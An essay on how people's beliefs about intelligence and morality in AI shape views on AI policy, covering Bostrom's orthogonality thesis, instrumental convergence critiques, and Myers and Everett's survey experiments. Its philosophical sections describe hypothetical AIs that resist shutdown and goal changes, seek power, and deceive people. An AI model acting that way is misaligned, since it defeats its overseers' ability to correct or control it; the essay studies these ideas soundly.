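# How beliefs about intelligence and morality shape public opinion on AI policy

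## What people might believe about intelligence and morality in machines

Beliefs about intelligence and morality concern whether being smart goes together with being good. People hold such beliefs about one another, and they can also apply them to artificial intelligence (AI), where the question is whether a far smarter AI would treat people better. Someone who thinks it would may see less need for regulation as systems improve, and may think that a law that slows development delays the arrival of a safer machine. Someone who expects a much smarter AI to turn against its makers has a reason to want limits on how capable systems become. Others think the question is misplaced because a machine only does what somebody uses it for, and they may want rules that bind companies and users. If an AI's intelligence doesn't indicate how it will treat people, regulators need separate evidence about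 its aims, however well it scores on tests of ability. None of these beliefs commits a person to a particular policy. For example, someone who expects smarter AI to be kinder can still want regulation to protect jobs.

### Terms and expectations

A lay theory, or folk theory, is a belief about how something works that a person holds without specialist study and often without stating it. In lay theories about AI, the words "intelligence" and "morality" each have more than one meaning.

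In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) distinguish general intelligence from instrumental intelligence. General intelligence is the broad ability that humans have, which includes thinking about one's own goals. Instrumental intelligence is skill at finding ways to reach a given goal. A chess program has plenty of instrumental intelligence within its game but no general intelligence. Morality can also be divided into competence and motivation. Moral competence is the ability to know moral norms, predict good and bad outcomes and explain moral judgements, while moral motivation is caring about avoiding harm, helping others and being fair. A skilled fraudster who knows which promises his victims expect him to keep may have moral competence but lack moral motivation.

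There are four main lay theories about intelligence and morality in machines. The benevolence expectation is the belief that an AI becomes more moral as it becomes more intelligent. The rebellion expectation is the belief that a sufficiently intelligent AI will resist or turn against humans. The tool view is the belief that an AI has no aims of its own, so the danger lies in the people who make or use it. Müller and Cannon come close to this view when they warn of the damage that AI could do "if designed or used badly". The fourth theory is that intelligence and morality are unconnected in machines.

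One person can hold several of these beliefs at once. She may regard the chatbot on her phone as a tool, expect a more intelligent medical AI to be more considerate of patients, and still fear that a superintelligence, an AI far more intelligent than any human, would rebel. She may never have compared these beliefs. She can also consistently think that an AI is both more moral and more dangerous, because a well-meaning system with great power can do great harm by mistake.

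### Intelligence without goodness

The belief that intelligence and morality are unconnected has a philosophical counterpart in the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom (2012) named in *The Superintelligent Will*. The thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent pursues for its own sake. "Orthogonal" refers to the axes of a graph, where a point's position on one axis doesn't determine its position on the other. By intelligence, Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve a given end.

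Nick Bostrom's best-known illustration is an AI whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. As this system grows more intelligent, it gets better at chemistry, logistics and predicting what people will do. It uses each improvement to make more paperclips, because better planning does not by itself give it a reason to want something else. It might come to understand human suffering in detail and use that knowledge only to forecast who will try to switch it off. The system would then have gained moral competence without gaining any moral motivation.

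Armstrong (2013), in *General Purpose Intelligence*, concedes that the orthogonality thesis is false if taken literally. An agent that wants above all to be less efficient will not stay intelligent for long, and a goal so complicated that it took twenty years to check would cripple any agent that had it. He defends the narrower claim that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, provided the goal is not too complex and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence.

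Armstrong then asks what would have to be true for every superintelligent system to converge on one morality. A designer who has an immoral goal, can build a superintelligence and suspects that its goals will drift towards goodness will use every available trick to prevent the drift. For convergence to hold, all such attempts must fail, and a self-improving AI must also be unable to keep its original goals. Armstrong finds this very unlikely. He also thinks that convergence appeals to people largely because of how it is worded. It sounds plausible that all rational beings would follow the same morality, but absurd that all highly efficient algorithms would carry out the same task. He illustrates this with an online commentator's question about how well a computer would have to play chess before it began to feed the hungry.

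Both philosophers are arguing about what is possible. Bostrom does not think it would be easy to give a superintelligence whatever goal one liked, and Armstrong does not regard his arguments as proof for the systems that humans could build. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, which reports experiments on whether people infer good conduct from intelligence, Myers and Everett (2026) point out that the thesis is also compatible with a positive correlation between the two in real AI systems. The thesis is therefore a problem for someone who relies on intelligence as a guarantee of good conduct, but it does not refute someone who merely expects smarter systems to behave better on the whole.

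### Similar means to different ends

Bostrom argues that agents with very different final goals would have reasons to pursue the same intermediate ones, which he calls instrumental convergence. This gives a reason to doubt that an AI that cared only about making paperclips would stay in its factory. It would have a reason to avoid shutdown, because it can make paperclips next year only if it still exists, and a reason to resist changes to its final goal, because they would result in fewer paperclips. Greater intelligence, better technology, and more matter and energy would also help it. The same reasoning applies to an AI whose goal is to calculate digits of pi or count grains of sand. Even a modest goal offers little protection. An AI that had made the 32 paperclips it set out to make could keep using resources to check that there really were 32, as long as the extra checking didn't interfere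 with anything else it cared about.

The outcome Bostrom describes resembles the rebellion people expect, but the motive is different. Many people imagine that a rebellious machine would resent its servitude or want to rule. Bostrom's argument doesn't require resentment, and he warns against attributing human drives to machines. He repeats the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's example of old science-fiction magazine covers, which showed bug-eyed monsters carrying off women in torn dresses, as though a creature that evolved entirely separately from humans would find human women attractive.

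Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that defenders of instrumental convergence slide from a weak claim to a very strong one. The weak claim, that power would help an agent reach most goals, is easy to accept. It is harder to show that most intelligent agents will pursue power, and much harder to show that they will pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Thorstad writes that money would help him with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. The catastrophic conclusion therefore requires an AI without competing values that restrain its pursuit of power, and Thorstad finds that the leading arguments do not show that such an AI is likely.

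Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic. He represents an agent's final goals by a utility function, which assigns every possible outcome a number between 0 and 1, and imagines drawing that function at random, with no outcome favoured in advance. Roughly, a goal is convergent if a rational agent with such random values is more likely than not to pursue it. Power is convergent on several definitions of power. In many situations, however, nobody can tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing what the agent wants, and the result predicts nothing in those cases. It predicts more about agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, so on Tarsney's account the argument applies far more to a superintelligence than to a customer-service chatbot.

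### The case that intelligence leads to goodness

The expectation that a smarter AI would be more benevolent has a long philosophical history. Its critics can accept that a smarter AI would know more about morality, but they deny that this knowledge would lead it to care about morality. Several philosophical traditions offer reasons to think it would.

The oldest argument that knowledge makes people good is in Plato's *Protagoras*, where Socrates asks whether someone who knows what is good and bad will ever act against that knowledge. Most people, he says, believe that a man can know what is best and still do something worse because pleasure overcomes him. Socrates gets his imagined opponents to agree that "good" just means pleasant on balance, once one counts the later pains. If so, the man overcome by pleasure has accepted a greater evil in exchange for a lesser good, which is a mistake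 in measurement. Near pleasures look bigger than distant ones, as near objects do, and an "art of measurement" would correct the error. On this view, wrongdoing is a form of ignorance, and a mind that measured perfectly would do no wrong.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato's Shorter Ethical Works* notes that this argument requires a stringent standard of knowledge, and that scholars dispute whether Socrates himself accepted its conclusion. For a defender of orthogonality, the argument's weak point is that it assumes the right goal. The person Socrates describes already wants to live well and only miscalculates how, whereas an AI that measured success in paperclips would use better measurement to make more paperclips.

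*Kant's Moral Philosophy*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that Immanuel Kant thought a single principle of rationality, the categorical imperative, binds all rational agents whatever they desire, so every immoral act is also irrational. But in *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals*, Kant counts intelligence and wit among the gifts that can become "extremely bad and mischievous" without a good will to direct them. In his sense, an AI would be a moral person only if it necessarily saw itself as bound by universal standards that it imposed on itself, and if its power of reason went beyond logic and the choice of means. His argument applies only to a being with that kind of reason, so it doesn't support the benevolence expectation for a machine that has merely become better at planning.

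In 1978, Alan Gewirth tried to derive morality from consistency alone. He argued that any agent that acts for a purpose needs freedom and some degree of well-being to act, so it must claim a right to them. Its only ground for this claim is that it is an agent, and since every other agent has the same ground, it would contradict itself by denying them the right. If this works, a more intelligent AI should be quicker to notice the contradiction, and Armstrong mentions that A. Kornai bases an approach to AI morality on Gewirth's argument. A skeptic would reject the step from needing something to claiming a right to it, because an AI may need freedom, and act to secure it, without ever claiming that anyone owes it freedom. It is also unclear why an AI should avoid contradicting itself. Bostrom makes a similar point about probability, that an agent has no general reason to remove every inconsistency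 from its beliefs, since some will never harm it.

Moral realism gives the most direct argument for expecting a more intelligent AI to be benevolent. On this view, moral claims state facts that hold whatever anyone thinks of them, and a better mind should discover more of these facts. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that if realism is true, an AI that was a genuine moral agent would align itself with objective values whether or not its designers wanted it to. To get from discovery to action, the argument must also assume that anyone who recognises a moral reason is moved by it. Philosophers such as Thomas Nagel and Russ Shafer-Landau have held that moral belief can motivate without a prior desire. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006), the opposing Humean view, that belief never motivates without a desire, probably remains dominant. The same entry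 reports that apparently all present-day philosophers reject the idea that moral motivation ordinarily overrides all other motives. This leaves a serious gap in the argument, because an AI might be moved a little by a moral reason and more by some other goal.

Critics of orthogonality dispute its definition of intelligence. Müller and Cannon argue that a human raised to count grains of sand could reflect on that goal and drop it, and they see no reason why a generally superintelligent AI could not do the same. They think people who fear superintelligence mean general intelligence when they predict that it will escape human control, but instrumental intelligence when they say that it could have any goal, so the two premises cannot be combined into one argument. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further and calls paperclip scenarios highly unrealistic, arguing that evolved intelligence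 is bound up with values from the start. But evolution ties intelligence to what an organism needs to survive and flourish, which falls short of concern for others.

The disagreement is sharpest over an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man cares about his future pains in the normal way, except that he is wholly indifferent to any pain that will fall on a future Tuesday. Bostrom argues that the man may be irrational but can still be a flawless planner, and so highly intelligent. The forum post *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* argues that a mind millions of times more capable than the best human mathematician would surely see that the day of the week makes no difference to pain, and would likewise see that paperclips are not worth pursuing. The post still gives the orthogonality thesis a nearly 50 per cent chance of being true. It also quotes the computer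 scientist Scott Aaronson, who accepts that an AI could master moral philosophy in order to deceive people and never use it to question its own directive, but finds this odd and denies that it is trivial.

A defender of orthogonality can answer that an AI needs a standard to evaluate its own goals. If it asks whether making paperclips is a good goal, it will judge by the values it already has and conclude that the goal is good. The dispute then depends on whether reasoning alone can supply a new standard. Hume and Kant disagreed about this, and philosophers still have not settled it. Anyone deciding how far to rely on a particular AI would be safer looking for evidence about its goals.

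The expectation that a smarter AI would be kinder also assumes that a moral machine would be good for people. A 2015 essay on the Oxford University Press blog imagines superintelligences that discover some cosmic purpose and abandon their earlier inclinations for it, and questions whether they would be friendly to humans. The forum poster accepts the most extreme version. If killing everyone were objectively good, he writes, it ought to happen. Few people who expect a smarter AI to be kinder can have that outcome in mind.

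### How people judge minds

Most people form an impression of an AI without going through any of these arguments, and psychologists have studied for decades how people form impressions of each other. According to Myers and Everett's account of this research, a person meeting a stranger needs to know whether the stranger wishes her harm and whether he is able to carry it out. People judge warmth or morality to assess a stranger's intentions, and competence, which includes intelligence and skill, to assess his ability. More recent work also separates warmth from morality, because a sociable person may be dishonest. Psychologists usually treat the dimensions as separable, since someone can be kind and inept, or capable and selfish.

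In practice, people's ratings on one dimension affect their ratings on the other. One cause is the halo effect, in which a good impression of someone in one respect raises ratings of them in unrelated respects. In 2018 research by Stellar and Willer, described by Myers and Everett, participants judged people who had acted immorally to be less competent, even though they also said that moral character should be irrelevant to how well someone does a job.

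A halo effect and a lay theory can produce the same answer on a questionnaire. Under a halo effect, a person who finds an AI impressive rates it higher on everything, including its morals. A person whose lay theory is a benevolence expectation rates a smarter machine as more moral because they believe, perhaps without saying so, that it will understand harm better and so avoid it. Researchers need more than a correlation between ratings of intelligence and morality to tell the two explanations apart.

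Several links connect such an impression to a law. Someone describes a system as intelligent, and listeners credit it with motives. The motives they imagine affect how much they trust or fear it, which may affect whether they want the government to restrict AI or are willing to let it decide about a loan or a medical treatment. Policymakers then make decisions with public opinion and their own lay theories in mind. The chain can break at any link. For example, a person may fear AI but oppose regulation because she trusts the government even less. Myers and Everett measured the early links, from intelligence to morality, trust and danger, but did not ask their participants about policy.

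## Experiments on whether people think a smarter AI is more moral

The most direct evidence that people infer morality from intelligence comes from nine studies in which Myers and Everett varied how intelligent an agent was and asked participants how moral they expected it to be. Participants consistently rated the more intelligent agent as more moral. However, the effect was small when the AI was already fairly capable. When asked simply how moral the AI was, participants rated even a superintelligent one as less moral than the average person.

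All the participants lived in the United Kingdom and took part through Prolific, a website that pays people to join research studies. Myers and Everett give the total as 3,895, although their nine sample sizes add up to 3,913. They call all nine studies preregistered, meaning that they recorded their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting data. In their supplement, they exclude Study 1a from this claim but link to a preregistration for it.

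### How the studies worked

In four pilot studies (A to D), participants judged only AI. In the five main studies (1a, 1b, 2a, 2b and 3), some participants judged a fictional system called OmegaAI and others judged a man called Tom, so Myers and Everett could check whether people reason about machines as they do about each other.

Some studies compared separate groups. In Study 1a, for example, one group read that experts had given OmegaAI a wide range of tests and found its intelligence extremely high, and that independent testers agreed. Another group read that its intelligence was very low. Both groups had to assume the experts were right. Each participant saw only one description, so they could not easily tell what the researchers were comparing.

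The other studies used an augmentation design, in which each participant rates an agent, reads that one of its traits has risen sharply, and rates it again. Participants in Study 1b first read about an agent of very low intelligence, either OmegaAI or Tom. A breakthrough in machine learning then made OmegaAI far more intelligent, while Tom took a newly developed pill that soon raised his intelligence to a superhuman level. This design makes it clear that only intelligence has changed, but also makes the study's purpose easier to guess.

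In Studies 1a and 1b, intelligence meant the ability to reason, understand the world, acquire knowledge and solve problems. Morality meant making good decisions, caring about others' welfare, avoiding harm and knowing the right thing to do. Participants answered one question about each trait on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("very much"). They also compared the agent with an average human on a scale from −3 to +3, where 0 meant equal.

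### Ratings of an AI's morality

In Pilot A, one group read an optimistic account saying that experts expected AI to become far more intelligent than any human, perhaps soon. The other group read a pessimistic account saying that AI could never become smart in the way humans are, and that chatbots only repeat words without understanding them. The optimistic group rated the morality of future AI at 3.20, and the pessimistic group rated it at 2.57. Even the optimistic group placed AI 1.16 points below an average human on the comparison scale. The claim that chatbots understand nothing may explain part of the gap between the groups, since a reader could reasonably conclude that such a system cannot support human values either.

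Pilot B produced a larger gap, with morality ratings of 3.65 for the intelligent version of OmegaAI and 2.72 for the unintelligent version. The intelligent version took minutes to identify a promising vaccine that scientists had spent years looking for, while the unintelligent version gave nonsensical answers and named proteins that do not exist. A vaccine saves lives, so participants may have been giving OmegaAI moral credit for doing good. Myers and Everett acknowledge this possibility, and they described intelligence in general terms in the later studies.

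The table gives the average ratings of AI from the six studies in which Myers and Everett asked about morality with a single question. In each pair, the first number is for the less intelligent AI and the second for the more intelligent one.

| Study | Comparison | Intelligence (1 to 7) | Morality (1 to 7) | Morality against an average human (−3 to +3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot A | Pessimistic or optimistic account of future AI | 4.21, 6.13 | 2.57, 3.20 | −1.65, −1.16 |
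| Pilot B | Failure or success at vaccine research | 3.60, 5.42 | 2.72, 3.65 | −1.60, −0.76 |
| Pilot C | ChatGPT-like system, before and after a breakthrough | 4.92, 5.87 | 3.22, 3.46 | −1.00, −0.77 |
| Pilot D | Basic autonomous agent, before and after a breakthrough | 2.93, 5.18 | 2.68, 3.12 | −1.55, −1.11 |
| Study 1a | Very low or extremely high intelligence | 2.25, 6.24 | 2.55, 3.49 | −1.51, −0.76 |
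| Study 1b | Very low intelligence, before and after a breakthrough | 2.35, 5.77 | 2.43, 3.54 | −1.62, −0.54 |

Pilot C is closest to the situation policymakers face, because it began with a system comparable to ChatGPT and ended with a superintelligent one. The AI's morality rating rose by only 0.24 points, compared with 1.11 points in Study 1b, where OmegaAI started out very unintelligent.

Much of this difference comes from how far ratings of the system's intelligence rose. Participants in Pilot C already considered the system fairly intelligent, and the breakthrough raised their rating of its intelligence by less than one point, compared with 3.42 points in Study 1b. Dividing the rise in morality by the rise in intelligence gives about 0.25 for Pilot C and 0.32 for Study 1b, which are much closer together than the rises in morality alone, 0.24 and 1.11. The calculation is rough because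 a scale that stops at 7 leaves little room to distinguish a clever machine from a superintelligent one.

After the change, the more intelligent AI scored between 3.12 and 3.65 for morality in all six studies, below the midpoint of 4. The less intelligent AI varied more, from 2.43 to 3.22. People could give these ratings because they believe that intelligence makes a machine good, or because they believe that a very stupid machine cannot be moral at all. Someone who holds only the second belief has no reason to expect a system to become more moral once it has passed some minimum of intelligence. The rise in Pilot C suggests that people expect some further improvement, but not much. Study 1b therefore overstates how much more moral people would expect an already capable system to become if its developers made it smarter.

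Tom's rating rose much less in Study 1b, from 3.99 to 4.22. Participants had rated him close to the average person in morality even when his intelligence was very low, so they evidently did not think an unintelligent man was a bad one. Myers and Everett suggest that people think of human morality as natural and intuitive, but expect a machine to need computing power to work out what is right. However, the evidence that people infer morality from intelligence more strongly for AI depends on the study design. In Study 1a, where separate groups judged the agents, the more intelligent version scored higher than the less intelligent one by 0.94 points for OmegaAI and 0.60 points for Tom, but the difference between these gaps was not statistically reliable.

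### Moral competence and moral motivation

A participant who calls a smarter AI "more moral" might mean only that it knows more about right and wrong. To find out, Myers and Everett divided morality into competence and motivation in Studies 2a, 2b and 3. They also asked participants to think of intelligence only as the agent's ability to achieve whatever goal it was working towards, which is close to Bostrom's definition. Someone who accepted his orthogonality thesis and kept to this definition would have no reason to expect the smarter agent to care more about people.

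Participants answered three questions about the agent's moral competence and three about its moral motivation, which covered avoiding harm, helping others and fairness. Myers and Everett averaged each set of three into one score.

In Study 2a, which compared separate groups, participants rated the highly intelligent OmegaAI higher than the unintelligent version for both competence (4.01 and 2.08) and motivation (4.03 and 2.77). The gap between the intelligent and unintelligent versions of Tom was larger for competence (5.64 and 3.05) but smaller for motivation (4.65 and 3.79). Participants thus expected intelligence to improve both moral knowledge and moral concern, especially knowledge.

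Study 2b used the augmentation design, and its results are easy to misread. Myers and Everett report a main effect of the augmentation on moral motivation of b = 0.84, where b is an estimated change in points on the 7-point scale. They also report an interaction of 0.91 between the augmentation and the type of agent. The average ratings in the supplement make clear how the two numbers fit together. Tom's motivation rose from 3.94 to 4.78, which is 0.84 points, and OmegaAI's rose from 2.76 to 4.51, which is 1.75. The statistical model therefore treats the human as the baseline. The 0.84 is Tom's rise alone, and the 0.91 is the extra amount for the AI:

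0.84 + 0.91 = 1.75

Anyone who took 0.84 to be the average for both agents would underestimate the AI's rise by about half.

By the same method, Tom's competence rose by 2.41 points and OmegaAI's by 2.51, so participants expected the two to gain almost the same amount of moral knowledge. They expected OmegaAI to gain about twice as much motivation as Tom, but it started well below him and still finished slightly behind.

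On the comparison scale, participants rated the augmented OmegaAI slightly above the average person in both competence (0.41) and motivation (0.35). Participants in Study 2a rated the highly intelligent version about equal to the average person. These ratings are more favourable than those from studies in which participants simply rated how moral the AI was, possibly because the word "moral" makes people think of a conscience or feelings, which they hesitate to attribute to a machine. The fairness question is partly about being unbiased and impartial, and people may think a computer is impartial because it does not care who wins. A high motivation score is therefore weaker evidence that participants believed OmegaAI cared about anyone.

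In Study 3, Myers and Everett asked participants directly how much the breakthrough had changed each trait. Participants answered on a slider from −50 (drastic reduction) to 50 (drastic increase), with 0 meaning no change. On average, they estimated that OmegaAI's moral competence had risen by 19.45 and its motivation by 14.19. The averages for Tom, the human, were 19.19 and 11.81, and the differences between him and OmegaAI were not statistically reliable. Study 2b had found a larger rise in motivation for the AI than for the human, but this difference did not appear when people estimated the change directly.

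Participants could have left every slider at zero if they thought that skill at reaching goals had no effect on morality. Their answers to the direct question suggest that many of them consciously believe a smarter AI is more moral, or at least accept the idea once someone raises it. Their answers about OmegaAI's motivation varied widely, with a standard deviation of 15.45, larger than the average rise. The average may therefore combine people who expected a large improvement with others who expected none.

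### Inferring intelligence from morality

Participants also inferred intelligence from morality. In Study 1a, Myers and Everett found that participants rated the highly moral Tom 5.24 for intelligence and the immoral Tom 3.81. The gap was smaller for OmegaAI, which scored 5.30 when highly moral and 4.69 when immoral. Immoral Tom was the only agent in these comparisons whom participants considered less intelligent than the average person. They still considered the immoral OmegaAI quite intelligent. In Study 1b, a sudden improvement in morality raised OmegaAI's intelligence rating by 0.99 points and Tom's by 0.55.

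The pilots gave less consistent results. When the ChatGPT-like system in Pilot C became "super moral", its intelligence rating rose only from 4.90 to 5.02, which could easily be chance, although participants rated it as more intelligent relative to a human. In Pilot D, the equivalent rating rose from 2.84 to 4.42. The wording probably contributed to this large increase. Participants read that the system had often been worse than ChatGPT at basic questions and was now astoundingly better at considering moral problems, so the description of its moral progress already implied that it could think better.

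Correlations from Study 1b can mislead readers about these beliefs. Before the augmentation, participants who rated Tom as more intelligent tended to rate him as less moral, and Myers and Everett take this to mean that people expected a smarter human to be less moral. But the calculation included some participants who had read that Tom was very unintelligent and others who had read that he was very immoral. These descriptions would produce a negative correlation even if every participant believed that smarter people are more moral.

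### Explanations of the inference

A halo effect, in which participants simply think well of an impressive machine, could account for much of this, but Myers and Everett argue that it is not enough because the ratings did not all rise together. Morality affected perceived intelligence more than intelligence affected perceived morality, the results differed between humans and AI, and intelligence raised ratings of moral competence more than ratings of moral motivation.

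The claim that morality has the larger effect is weak for AI. In Study 1b it holds for Tom, whose rated intelligence rose by 0.55 after the moral improvement, while his rated morality rose by only 0.23 after the increase in intelligence. For OmegaAI the figures are 0.99 and 1.11, a slight difference in the opposite direction. The main effect that Myers and Everett report again applies only to the human. Pilot D does show a large asymmetry for AI, but its wording may explain that. A halo effect could also produce an asymmetry. Myers and Everett note that morality matters especially when people form impressions of each other, and learning that someone is cruel may affect every other judgement of him more than learning that he is slow.

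The differences between humans and AI don't rule out a halo effect either. Participants gave the unintelligent Tom a near-average moral rating and the unintelligent OmegaAI a very low one, so the AI's rating had more room to rise. The difference between competence and motivation is better evidence against a halo effect, because it suggests that participants thought about what each question meant instead of raising every rating equally. The danger ratings are also hard to reconcile with a halo effect, since a better general impression should make an AI seem less dangerous, and greater intelligence usually didn't have that effect.

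Together, these results make it unlikely that a halo effect is the whole explanation, but it may still contribute. A stronger test would give OmegaAI an admirable quality unrelated to ethics or thinking, such as very low energy use. If that raised its moral rating as much as a gain in intelligence does, the expectation that a smarter AI is more benevolent would be largely a side effect of admiration.

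Another explanation is that people use the word "moral" partly to mean knowing what to do in a difficult situation, which takes intelligence. Studies 1a and 1b defined morality to include making good decisions and knowing the right thing to do, so some of the rise in those studies follows from the definition. The definition does not so easily explain why participants also expected the smarter agent to be more concerned about harm. But a machine that cannot recognise an injury can hardly be concerned about one, and Studies 2a and 2b both used a very unintelligent agent as the comparison. Myers and Everett could repeat Study 2b with a system that is already competent to test whether people expect motivation to keep rising after the machine understands what harm is.

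People may also be anthropomorphizing AI by applying to machines a pattern they believe they have seen in humans. Myers and Everett think this explanation fits poorly with their finding that intelligence sometimes affected judgments of the AI more than judgments of Tom, since a belief carried over from humans should not be stronger for machines. That finding is only limited evidence against the explanation, because the difference was absent in Study 3 and OmegaAI started so much lower than Tom in the studies where it appeared.

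An experiment provides some evidence against one version of this explanation, in which people first come to see a smarter AI as more human and then credit it with human morals. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) had 115 people in the Los Angeles area talk to a chatbot running on Google's Gemini 2.0. For 58 of them, the researchers instructed the chatbot to vary its warmth and its competence between minimal, medium and maximal levels. The chatbot seemed 1.31 points more human on a 7-point scale at the highest level of warmth than at the lowest, but greater competence had no reliable effect on how human it seemed. People could still use what they know about clever people as a guide to clever machines, without thinking that the machines are human in any other way.

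Trust in developers could produce the same ratings, since participants may assume that a company able to build a superintelligence would take care to make it behave well. Myers and Everett reply that the breakthrough concerned only intelligence and that they found a similar inference for Tom, who has no developer. But people can expect the same thing of Tom and OmegaAI for different reasons, and participants in Pilots C and D did read that the new technique had exceeded the expectations of OmegaAI's developers. A study could test how much the developer matters by telling some participants that a hospital built OmegaAI and others that an arms manufacturer did.

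Ignorance of AI does not seem to be the cause. In most of the studies, people who considered themselves more familiar with AI gave much the same moral ratings as everyone else. In some later studies, Myers and Everett added a short quiz with questions such as which of several customer services uses AI. Scores did not predict moral ratings in Study 1b. In Study 2b, people with higher scores rated all the agents, human and artificial, as slightly less morally competent, but most participants answered every question correctly, so the quiz could not distinguish well between them. The quiz was also too basic to show whether technical training would weaken the inference.

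### People with enhanced intelligence

Research on human enhancement seems at first to contradict the Myers and Everett results. *Treatments approved, boosts eschewed* (Koverola, Kunnari and colleagues, 2022) reports six experiments on reactions to brain implants that improve memory, general intelligence or emotional stability. People mostly approved of implants that relieved an ailment or brought someone up to the best normal human performance, but were more opposed to those that gave superhuman abilities.

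Myers and Everett summarise this work as linking superhuman cognitive ability to perceived immorality and dehumanisation (seeing someone as less than fully human). They suggest that enhancing a person offends people's sense of purity and naturalness, which would not apply to a machine that was artificial from the start. Koverola and colleagues provide some support for this, finding that opposition was stronger among people who are easily disgusted by sexual matters and weaker among those with more exposure to science fiction. *Moral psychology and artificial agents (part two)*, a review of research in this area, also attributes the condemnation of brain implants and mind uploading to sexual disgust.

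However, the two sets of experiments tested different things. Koverola and colleagues measured whether people approved of the implant, thought it fair, and dehumanised the person who had it. Someone may object to an implant because it gives a student an unfair advantage in an exam and still expect that student to be kind. Disapproval of the enhancement is therefore weak evidence that people think enhanced intelligence makes a person less moral.

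Tom is also an enhanced human, because a pill gave him superhuman intelligence. Participants in Study 1b rated him slightly more moral after he took it, and ratings of his moral motivation rose more clearly in Study 2b. If unease about unnatural enhancement lowered moral ratings, it did not cancel the benefit that participants expected from intelligence. It might still have reduced Tom's gains, in which case the inference from intelligence to morality would look stronger for AI than for humans only because of how people feel about the pill. Tom also began with very low intelligence, so participants may have seen the pill partly as a treatment, which Koverola's participants tended to accept.

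### Evidence from outside Britain

Myers and Everett's paper appeared in June 2026, and there seems to be no direct replication outside Britain yet. *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) provides the nearest American evidence. In that study, 270 Reddit users saw an AI assistant on a Reddit page. For some, the assistant only summarised a post, and for others it also tagged the topic and checked facts. Half also saw a brief explanation of its output.

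People who thought the assistant more intelligent also rated it higher for benevolence (being attentive to their interests) and integrity (being principled). This would be expected if Americans made the same inference as the British participants. But Mao and colleagues measured all these impressions at the same time, so a halo effect could explain the pattern equally well. Neither the extra functions nor the explanation reliably made the assistant seem more intelligent, so the experiment could not test how a change in perceived intelligence affects perceived benevolence. The result suggests that making an AI seem smarter may be harder in practice than in the British studies, where participants had to accept a statement that experts had established the AI's intelligence.

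In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), participants rated 14 kinds of AI and 12 other entities. Those that seemed to have more mental agency, roughly the capacity to think and act, also seemed to have more moral agency. Moral agency is the capacity to act rightly or wrongly, which immoral people also have, so this finding is more about perceived moral competence than perceived goodness.

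People may also expect a clever agent to have a different morality from a kind one. In *The Effects of Social Perception on Moral Judgment*, a study with about 45 participants, people expected a competent person to favour consequentialist choices, which are based on their results, more than a warm person would. They expected the warm person to follow moral rules. If people think the same way about machines, they may believe that a smarter AI would be more willing to sacrifice one person to save five. Some would consider that more moral and others less, and researchers cannot distinguish between these two views by only asking how moral the AI is.

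### Limits of the experiments

All nine of Myers and Everett's samples were British people who answer surveys online, with an average age in the early to mid-forties. They may differ from other British adults, and people in countries with different religious traditions or experience of technology may connect intelligence and morality differently. The participants also judged OmegaAI against the ChatGPT of the time, and people who now use more capable systems every day may start with different expectations.

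Another weakness is the use of single questions, such as "How moral do you think OmegaAI is?" Each person has to decide what morality in a machine would be, and people may use the scale differently for a machine and a man. A 4 might mean an average person when they rate Tom and an average AI when they rate OmegaAI. Myers and Everett reduced this problem with the scale that compared both agents with an average person, and the results were broadly similar. The problem affects comparisons between Tom and OmegaAI much more than it affects the rise in ratings for either one.

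Participants may have guessed the hypothesis, especially in the augmentation studies, where they rated an AI's morality, read only about a large increase in its intelligence, and then rated its morality again. They may have concluded that the researchers expected a different answer the second time. Guessing cannot easily explain the whole effect, because the effect also appeared when each participant saw only one description. The very small change in Pilot C also suggests that participants did not simply raise their ratings whenever the design encouraged it. Still, the wording in Study 1a encouraged participants to base their answers on intelligence, because it asked what they expected OmegaAI to be like "given" its high intelligence.

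Finally, participants in these studies didn't use OmegaAI and had nothing to lose by misjudging it. When people use a real system, they see its mistakes, how politely it responds and sometimes its refusals, and these may affect their opinion of its morals more than a description of its intelligence does. Myers and Everett propose experiments in which participants watch an AI give advice, make moral decisions or play games that depend on trust, and then judge whether a skilful AI also seems moral.

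## Whether more capable AI systems do behave better

Some participants expected a smarter OmegaAI to be more moral. OmegaAI is imaginary, but researchers can compare this expectation with how real systems behave. The expectation could rest on several different claims. The strongest is that intelligence guarantees morality, which the orthogonality thesis denies. A weaker claim is that more intelligent systems currently behave better, whatever the reason. A further claim is that they would still behave better if developers stopped training them to behave well. Someone could correctly describe how today's systems behave while misunderstanding the cause.

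### Agreement with human moral judgements

The evidence that more capable systems are more moral comes mainly from tests of their judgement. The Moral Machine, an online experiment, collected 40 million decisions from people around the world about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, gave similar dilemmas to 75 versions of large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. They ranged in size from 0.27 billion to about 1,000 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

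Takemoto calculated how strongly each of nine factors, such as age, species and obeying the traffic signal, affected a model's choices. The distance D between a model and the human participants combines the differences on all nine:

D = √[(m₁ − h₁)² + (m₂ − h₂)² + … + (m₉ − h₉)²]

Here m is the model's value for a factor and h is the human value. Larger models were closer to people, with a rank correlation of −0.73 between size and distance. Distance was roughly proportional to S^−0.10, where S is the model's size, so a model ten times as large was about 21 per cent closer. At that rate, halving the distance would take a model about a thousand times (2¹⁰) as large. Size accounted for half of the variation between models. Models that reasoned at length before answering were also closer to people, especially among smaller models.

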